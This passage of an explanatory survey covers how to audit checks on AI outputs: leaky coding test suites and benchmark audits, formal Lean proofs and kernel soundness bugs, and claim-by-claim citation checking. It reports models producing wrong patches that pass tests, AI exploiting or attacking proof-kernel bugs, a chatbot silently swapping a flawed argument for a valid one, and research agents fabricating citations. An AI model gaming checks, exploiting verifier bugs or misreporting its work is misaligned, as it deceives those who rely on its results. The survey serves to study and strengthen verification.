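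A program that fails extra tests isn't always wrong, though, because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of Python exercises with about 3 tests each, and an extended version with about 105. A small model in training produced 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Zhang judged all of them under written rules and found genuine errors in about 48 percent, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61 percent. The figures with two other models were 45 and 63 percent. Counting all 2,821 programs as wrong would have roughly doubled the number of errors.

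For larger software, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in attempts that had already passed. An AI agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes tests for those that an attempt seems to violate. The system keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. If the attempt fails the test, a second agent decides whether the task description required the tested behavior. On five benchmarks, the system rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts by leading models (34.4 percent), which lowered the share of all attempts counted as solving their task from 50.6 to 33.2 percent.

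Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a far lower error rate on DeepSWE, one of the same five benchmarks. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five top models and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9 percent, whereas Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5 percent of passing attempts. The studies used different models and attempts, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gap. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches, or 40 percent, behaved differently from the reference solution on something the task description asked for. Two AI reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong. A stricter AI review of those 47 confirmed 12 as wrong, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. So the studies seem to find a similar amount of deviation but disagree about how much of it is error. No human labelled any of Rajan's cases, and Rajan describes the count of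 12 as a lower bound, so the true rate for DeepSWE is still unknown.

Another way to test a suite is to ask a model for a wrong patch that passes. This shows whether the tests accept wrong patches, whether or not a model would submit one unprompted. Training a model on test results can teach it to do so. Gupta and Joshi report that this attack succeeded on 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that engineers had screened. They took that figure from an early version of Rajan's paper, and Rajan has since lowered it to 22.4 percent of 49 tasks. On three tasks, the supposedly wrong patch was actually the correct fix.

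Even the corrected figure depends heavily on the set-up. A stronger attacker succeeded on 57.8 percent of the tasks. The original attacker's success rate falls to 8.2 percent if a patch counts only when it misbehaves on a case that the bug report describes. All these numbers come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

### Right programs that fail

OpenAI looked into the opposite error when progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed down. It selected the 138 of the 500 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these tasks.

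In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of the developers' own fix. One task is to make a program that draws diagrams of code take type hints into account. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that the task didn't describe. In the SymPy task, for example, the original patch fixed three separate problems and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only the missing root. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

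The 59.4 percent applies to the 138 tasks that a good model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the full 500. The other 362 tasks may have flaws too, and choosing tasks by repeated failure would tend to miss tests that are too weak rather than too strict.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated only the flagged tasks, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and the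 engineers counted 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The 445 tasks that passed the filter were treated as sound in both counts. Checking a random sample of them would have helped estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed, but OpenAI reports no such check. The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers gave as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent.

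In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks, repairing 391 and removing 89. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours.

| Problem | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or its environment decides the result | 247 | Right patches fail |
| The tests require something that the instructions don't state | 141 | Right patches fail |
| The tests leave part of the change unchecked | 34 | Wrong patches pass |
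| The instructions give away the solution | 22 | The task is too easy |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Right patches fail |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

These 480 tasks are 66 percent of the benchmark, but they were not necessarily all broken in OpenAI's sense. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to run only the few tests needed instead of the whole project's.

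Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks. The repairs did more to get correct patches accepted than to get wrong ones rejected. The engineers removed the tasks whose tests they had found too weak, but with one exception they wrote no new tests. When Rajan then had a model attack 100 of the repaired tasks, the model found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them.

A model can also pass a test because it has seen the solution. OpenAI found that every leading model it tried could recite the original fix or exact details of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a model with internet access copied published solutions for 351 of the tasks it solved. After Dan and colleagues blocked the site hosting the solutions, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The copied patches were correct and the tests worked as intended, but the original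 score didn't measure whether the model could write the patches itself.

### Patches that pass and patches that people would accept

Tests don't check whether code is readable or fits the rest of a project. In a study from March 2026, four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project) of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. Without knowing who had written each patch, they said whether they would merge it or ask for changes.

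The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68 percent of them. Even expert review is therefore noisy, and it would be unfair to expect AI patches to reach 100 percent. The researchers divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a model scores 50 percent if maintainers would merge 34 percent of its patches. Merge rates were on average 24 points lower than the test scores after this adjustment, and about 35 points lower without it.

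Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The 24-point gap is therefore an estimate of how far tests overstate the number of patches that people would accept, and only part of it comes from faulty code.

The researchers warn against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after a first review. Better prompts might solve many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. But they also ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

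The models are also old, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and even the newest dates from 2025. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappears among models that were the best at their release. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the gap between merge rates and test scores is larger or smaller for current models.

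### What a pass is worth

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, a pass was weaker evidence that an output was right when fewer of the outputs were right to begin with. On very hard problems, it can be very weak evidence. Suppose that only 1 percent of a model's attempts at such a problem are right, and that the check accepts 95 percent of right answers (its sensitivity) and 5 percent of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right, and the check accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 590 accepted attempts, or about 16 percent, are right.

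The same calculation is quicker with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is right by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 95 / 5 = 19. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 19 to 99, which is a probability of 16 percent, as before.

| Attempts that are right | Accepted attempts that are right, if 5% of wrong ones pass | The same, if 0.5% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
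| 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 68% | 95% |
| 1% | 16% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 16% |

The finding that more than 99 percent of accepted maths answers are right needs the same caution. If half of the answers were right before checking and exactly 99 percent of the accepted ones are right, passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 99. On a problem where only 1 percent of attempts are right, a pass would make the odds even, so half of the accepted answers would be wrong.

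Retrying until an attempt passes doesn't make that attempt more likely to be right. In the first example, the chance is still 16 percent, however many attempts failed before it. Rerunning the same tests doesn't help either, because a wrong program that passed once will pass again. Passing a second check with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would raise the chance to 78 percent. The gain is smaller in practice, because two test suites written from the same vague description will probably miss some of the same cases.

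### How to audit a check

Users of an answer key or test suite can measure its errors by using it to grade outputs already known to be right or wrong. The easiest to use are the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty output or unchanged code, which should fail. Dan and colleagues confirmed both results for all 642 of their repaired tasks. This check takes only computing time and finds the worst faults, such as grading software that fails everything.

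The next test uses correct outputs written in a different form. For answers, these are equivalent rewrites like Xin's, which need no labelling and run on ordinary processors. The rewrites have to vary. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports that a scorer accepted 247 of 248 correct inputs, but 201 of these were the reference answers themselves. The one it rejected was a plain-text fraction with brackets around the numbers, where the key had a typeset fraction.

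More complicated outputs need their own conversions to a standard form before they are compared. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a checker for geometric shapes that rejected 6 of 24 valid outputs, each time because the output divided the same surface into different pieces.

For code, a second solution by someone who hasn't seen the first is the equivalent of a rewrite. When Dan and colleagues changed a task's instructions, they gave the new text to an engineer who knew neither the original task nor the reference patch, and kept the change only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests.

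The audit also needs wrong outputs that a checker might accept. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a language-model answer grader on 114 constructed cases, including different answers, empty answers and whole numbers that were off by one. The grader's only mistake was accepting an empty answer, which a simple rule can prevent. Off-by-one cases should include both small and large numbers, because Xin's faulty checker showed no errors below 10,000. For scientific tasks, Rajan corrupted correct outputs by scaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows. Of 40 graders, 5 accepted at least one clearly wrong output.

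Constructed cases don't occur in the same proportions as a model's real mistakes, so somebody also has to examine real acceptances and rejections. Reviewing rejected outputs, as Xu and colleagues did, reveals false negatives, and reviewing accepted ones, as Yao and colleagues did, reveals false positives. The review should include some randomly chosen outputs and tasks that no filter has flagged. Yao and colleagues reduced the cost by auditing a random selection of attempts and then running each new test on all other attempts at the same task. On three benchmarks, this found 72 percent of the errors for 15 percent of the cost.

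The last step is to repair the errors and check the repairs. If the key is wrong, the auditor corrects it and grades the stored outputs again. If the tests require something that the instructions don't mention, the instructions should state the required behavior without revealing how the reference solution achieves it. If the tests check too little, the auditor should add more. Rajan had a model write such additional tests, and 61.9 percent of those that gave a clear result failed on the correct solution. Running each new test on the reference solution catches these faulty tests if the reference is correct, but 11 percent of HumanEval's problems had incorrect reference solutions. The new test should also fail on the wrong program that prompted it, because otherwise that program would still pass.

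## Checking machine-written formal proofs

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, whereas a test suite tries a program on only some inputs and an answer key covers only the last line of a solution. People and AI models write formal proofs in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks reasoning. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

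Formal proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can fill space, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

### What the kernel checks

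Lean separates the statement of a theorem from its proof. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, give the example of a classic inequality: if neither a nor b is negative, the square root of their product is at most their average. In Lean, the statement reads

`theorem am_gm (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) : Real.sqrt (a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2`

This introduces two real numbers, assumes that neither is below 0, and then states the claim. The proof starts from the fact that (√a − √b)² is never negative, expands the square to get a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0, and rearranges. An author types this as a few short commands. Lean expands them into a full proof in which each step applies a rule of logic, an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem. The earlier theorems often come from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. A small program called the kernel then checks every step.

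Users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that users need to trust only the kernel, which checks the proof as untrusted input. The kernel's verdict is just as reliable when a model found the proof by luck or by reasoning that makes no sense.

The kernel's rules could in principle contradict each other. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is exactly as strong as standard set theory plus an axiom about very large sets, at least for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts that version of set theory therefore has no extra reason to doubt Lean's rules.

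The kernel checks the whole proof, but not whether the statement matches what its author meant. If someone types the assumptions as 1 ≤ a and 1 ≤ b, the kernel still accepts a correct proof, even though the theorem no longer covers a = 1/2.

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, set out four questions for readers of claimed Lean proofs. They are whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

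### Does the statement match the claim?

Buzzard's example is a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed. Nobody could prove it, though, so someone would discover the mistake as soon as they tried.

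A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately introduced one into Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered statement requires only that subtracting the target from the sum of the two primes gives 0. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, since the altered statement is true, but that statement is not Goldbach's conjecture.

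A Lean expert can usually spot such errors by reading the statement, but the statement may depend on long definitions. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines that aren't in Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. They include definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

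Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct. The proof is evidence against some errors. For example, a wrong definition of one sporadic group would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence against that kind of error.

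The largest test of this question so far began on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. The papers claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and about 45 percent of them came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that for around 38 of them (13 percent), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered a paper's main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published some formalizations before they were finished.

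Three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error. The three retractions are weak evidence of the overall error rate, because they include only the mistakes that someone has found. Buzzard has no reason to think the Lean-backed papers will fail any of the four tests, but notes that for many of them nobody has run all four yet.

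Even when the code states the right theorem, a result labelled "proved" can be narrower than the label suggests. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a joint project that seeks faster ways to multiply large integers. Its website marked 5 of its 10 goals as proved, but only 3 of the proofs established the full claim, and the other 2 covered special cases. In another session, a model produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted but that made no progress toward the actual goal.

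Checking a statement takes much less work than checking a proof. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that about ten hours of classes were enough to check with confidence that AI had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly. An author knows what the theorem should mean, and *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that relies on this knowledge. It shows the author each assumption of the Lean theorem next to the matching assumption in the paper, and marks any that the paper leaves implicit. On one paper, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

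*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that a program can't directly compare a formal statement with an informal one, because a mechanical comparison needs two formal texts. Somebody would first have to formalize the informal claim, and that formalization could also be wrong. Checking it raises the same problem, so at some point somebody has to judge whether a formal text means what they intended.

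A language model can judge whether a formal statement is faithful without a second formal text, but it makes mistakes. In results that Mickus and Petkevičius cite, 17.9 percent of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted as faithful were weakened versions. GPT-6 Sol accepted no weakened statements but recognized only 52.4 percent of the faithful ones. A model this cautious can save people time by approving the easy cases, but they would still have to read every statement it rejects.

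### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project expands its commands into full proofs and passes them to the kernel to be checked. Until someone compiles the project, the text in its files may look like a proof but hasn't been verified.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary commands, including ones that delete files. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard refused to make any claims about the proof until it had compiled, and Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it did compile. Most readers don't have such a machine, so for a proof of this size they have to rely on someone else's report that the check succeeded.

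Rechecking a compiled proof can be fast. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of the newer kernels takes about 100 seconds to check all of Mathlib (2.5 million lines of source code) after Lean has exported it.

Code that compiles today may also stop compiling later. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the people behind a website applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files of their own. All six kernels they tried accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. A published proof should therefore name the version it needs. The first question revealed more problems than the second, as 13 of the site's statements claimed more than the files proved.

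### Which axioms does the proof use?

In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a missing step. Lean then treats the missing claim as an axiom and checks the rest of the proof. Authors can also declare their own axioms, so a model could declare Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes without proof, including assumptions in the earlier theorems it relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes three standard axioms as harmless. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one is the axiom of choice, and one allows equivalent objects to be treated as equal. Any other entry needs an explanation. It might come from a `sorry`, for example, or from a long calculation that compiled code ran and the kernel accepted without repeating.

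A theorem's list of axioms can also change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland found that eight theorems kept the same meaning but had the axiom of choice added to their lists because a new release of Lean used a different proof of a basic fact about numbers.

An AI's code could also change how Lean interprets the statement, for instance by giving a familiar symbol a new meaning. The Lean manual therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with the tool comparator. The user writes the intended statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks that it proves exactly the trusted statement using only axioms the user has allowed. It also reruns the proof through Lean's kernel and, optionally, through other kernels. Comparator can't detect a mistake in the user's own statement.

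### Does a second kernel agree?

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it.

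De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to how Lean's kernel handles nested definitions, in which the definition of one new type of object contains another. The kernel simplifies such definitions before checking them, and in doing so it could drop a part it had not yet examined. The disproof used an invalid expression in that part to derive a contradiction. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the same method could prove any statement. Lean's ordinary checks would have caught the expression before it reached the kernel, but the disproof's code bypassed them by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

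Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used a bug in Lean's kernel to prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms, so checking the axioms would not have helped. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could also be exploited through comparator. Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to the kernel on July 28, and de Moura's team published a fix an hour after that report.

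The disproof had also passed an older version of Nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but that version had an unrelated one, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof exploited both bugs to pass both kernels.

Paulson and de Moura drew opposite lessons from this case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Paulson sees storing full proofs for a second checker as a burden, given that the second checker can fail too, and prefers kernels that do less. De Moura thinks the case supports using second kernels, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each kernel to pass.

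The details support de Moura, as long as users keep their kernels up to date. The current Nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because it copied the faulty part of Lean's design. According to the Lean Language Reference, Nanoda accepted a false proof that relied on another kernel bug, while lean4lean probably would have rejected it. Current versions of all three would probably have stopped both proofs, but no two of them are fully independent.

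AI is good at finding such bugs. One researcher found an earlier one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it didn't affect comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more that were found by having AI attack the kernel as a test. However, in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to.

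Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, has a proof of its own correctness. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Mathematicians used con-leche, among other tools, to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

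AI-written results often come as a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for the kernel to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean proof may confirm only the theorem, not the paper's argument for it.

In one test, a chatbot received a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the flawed argument was sound.

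Revising Lean code until the kernel accepts it encourages a model to replace the written argument with a different one. If the written argument has a mistake, the model can succeed only by doing so.

Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for a major result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. According to the paper, *m* + 4 derivatives of one function are enough at one step to control *m* derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires *m* + 5, so it is weaker. At another step, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method.

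They agree that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper contains an error. But they argue that the paper's intermediate results still need ordinary review, which matters to anyone who wants to use one of those results elsewhere. For example, a mathematician who needs the version with *m* + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean code for it.

Some researchers argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than deciding which programs halt. This result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper, whose author can usually rewrite a sentence after learning that it is ambiguous. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) splits written proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into parts and formalizes them one by one, so that Lean checks the argument as written. If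 a formal proof doesn't follow the written one in this way, somebody has to check the written argument step by step.

### Correctness and understanding

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) returns to this argument and calls OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" of mathematics.

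Part of their case concerns definitions. Euler stated that for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2, but it is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians spent a century working out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton expect formal proofs of interesting theorems to fail because their definitions will likewise keep needing repair. The completed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem counts against that prediction, but the worry about definitions is sound and is the reason for Buzzard's first question.

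DeMillo and Lipton also object that a formal proof only moves the need for trust elsewhere, because a reader has to trust the model, its translation into Lean, the kernel and the software that runs the kernel. But the reader doesn't have to trust the model, since the kernel checks the proof wherever it came from. They suggest that the retracted OpenAI papers show machine-checked proofs are fragile, but those papers had no Lean code.

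Their concern about the kernel is more convincing. A single false theorem in a shared library could make every other statement provable, which could undermine any proof that uses the library. But a computer can recheck every formal proof, which nobody can do for all of printed mathematics. After the July bug, Brossard advised organizations to rerun their stored proofs on the corrected kernel.

Even if the definitions are right and the kernel has no bugs, DeMillo and Lipton would still question the use of a proof that nobody can read. They think a proof is valuable mainly for ideas that other people can learn and apply to new problems, and a verdict of "verified" conveys none of those ideas. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) raises the related concern that a model rewarded only for formal correctness in training could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every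 check but offer little insight. Checking proofs with more kernels doesn't address this objection, because it accepts that the proofs are correct.

Hales cares most that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough for science and civilization to build on. Someone who uses a theorem to design a bridge needs it to be true and may never read its proof. Buzzard makes the narrower claim that Lean code is important evidence of correctness, but that AI-generated code needs the four tests first. Neither position implies that a kernel check explains anything. Hales and Buzzard differ from DeMillo and Lipton mainly over how much a correct but unexplained theorem is worth.

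A person can also believe a checked theorem and still want to understand it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority. Friedman does not claim to know a result until after studying it.

Checking can also help people think. Taylor writes papers of more than 100 pages whose five or six parts all have to fit together. Once Lean has confirmed one part, it is safer to try something bold in the next. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support very large-scale formalization but oppose calls to do it as quickly as possible, because they think a badly made library would do lasting damage.

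*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that the 1979 paper was right that mathematicians accept proofs through a social process but wrong about where that process would end up. By 2026, mathematicians generally trusted the kernel to check proofs and had begun to argue about whether the formal statement expressed the intended theorem.

### Verified software

Lean can check proofs about programs too. The specification takes the place of the theorem's statement, and the proof shows that the program meets the specification for every possible input. For the Dictionary exercise described earlier, a proof could cover every sequence of additions and lookups, while a thousand random tests would cover at most a thousand. But if the specification doesn't mention capital letters, the proof can't show how the program should treat them.

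An omitted requirement can matter a great deal, as with a program that sorts a list:

| What the specification requires | A bad program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list every time |
| The output is in order and has the same items as the input | Takes a century to sort a thousand items |
| The same, within a fixed number of steps | Also copies the items to a public website |

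A kernel would correctly accept a proof for each of these programs. Adding requirements rules out more of them, but only those that fail in ways somebody has thought of.

Brossard points out that the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires a mathematical proof that the product matches its specification. If the specification for a smart card omits a way of stealing its key, the card can still be certified with that weakness.

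The proof also describes the program as mathematics, but the program runs on a real machine. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* recalls the philosopher James Fetzer's argument that no proof can establish how a physical machine will behave. Ordinary software also runs between the program and the machine. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in the code that Lean uses to split text. The bug made Lean display a nonsensical short proof of the theorem as checked, although the kernel's logic was not at fault. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

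The con-leche kernel is itself verified software. Its proof rules out errors in the checking method, but bugs in Lean's compiler or in the software that runs compiled programs could still produce a wrong verdict. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then proved that the translation follows the same method. Users can run both versions, and de Moura thinks the two languages' tools are very unlikely to share a bug that would make both verdicts wrong.

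Assuming that set theory is sound, con-leche's proof guarantees consistency, meaning that the kernel never accepts theorems that contradict each other. A kernel that rejected every proof would also meet this specification, so the developers had to run con-leche on real proofs, such as those in Mathlib, to see that it accepts valid ones.

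## Checking reports and written reasoning claim by claim

Most reports and explanations have no answer key, no tests and no formal version that a proof checker could check. An auditor can still verify such a text by splitting it into claims or steps and checking each one. The auditor must also ask whether the text as a whole leaves out something important or concludes more than those claims or steps support.

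### From a text to a list of verdicts

Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "it doubled that year" becomes "the company's revenue doubled in 2024". Splitting a text into claims can also change its meaning: "the drug works if patients eat less salt" must not become "the drug works". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees that the pieces preserve the truth of the original, so the auditor has to check them against it. Models usually split text well. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two doctors examined 469 facts that models had extracted from medical conclusions and found 96.4 percent faithful to the text.

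Before looking for evidence, the auditor decides which sources count and on what date the claim has to be true. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Their auditors judged every claim as of a stated date, which mattered because the answers to 46 percent of the questions could change over time. The auditors could use only sites on an approved list, such as those of ministries and newspapers. The list left out two fact-checking sites, where an auditor might have found a ready-made verdict.

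The evidence may support a claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. Niwa and colleagues' auditors could not settle 29 percent of the claims, although almost all of them came with pages to read. Of the claims they did settle, 21 percent were wrong.

Claims also differ in importance. In an answer to "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", a mistake about the ambulance fee is worse than a mistake about what the hospital charges later. Niwa and colleagues studied 1,913 claims, of which only a quarter directly answered the question asked. All six models they tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on those claims than on the supplementary ones, so the models' average accuracy overstated how well they checked the direct answers.

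### Three questions about a citation

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't contain the claim attributed to it, or contains the claim but is wrong. A good audit checks for each problem separately and records the results.

A program can check whether a link works and whether the source's title and authors match the citation. If a paywall or an error page blocks access, the auditor can't tell whether the source supports the claim. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI research reports, therefore gives such cases a separate label.

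An auditor has to open the source to find out whether it says what the text claims. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that they didn't give enough information. An LLM judge that saw only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot. On a larger set of claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57 to 59 percent without the source and 78 to 80 percent with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong claims a judge flags and the share of right claims it accepts, so guessing gives 50 percent.

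The checker also needs the relevant part of the source. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), an automated scorer rejected 14 claims that two human annotators had both accepted. The software had cut off the source passage for each of these claims after 1,500 characters, and in 13 cases some of the claim's key terms appeared only in the part that was removed.

If the cited source doesn't support a claim, another source may. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked such claims against everything an AI research agent had retrieved. They called a claim misattributed if an uncited document supported it and fabricated if none did. On 100 tasks chosen to provoke errors, six agents fabricated 10 to 15 percent of their claims and misattributed another 7 to 21 percent. A misattributed claim needs a new citation, but a fabricated one may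 have to be removed.

Citations can become less accurate as a model searches more. Onweller, Lumer and Huber (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested separately whether links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant and whether they supported the stated facts. For two leading models, accuracy on factual support fell by about 42 percent on average as the number of tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150.

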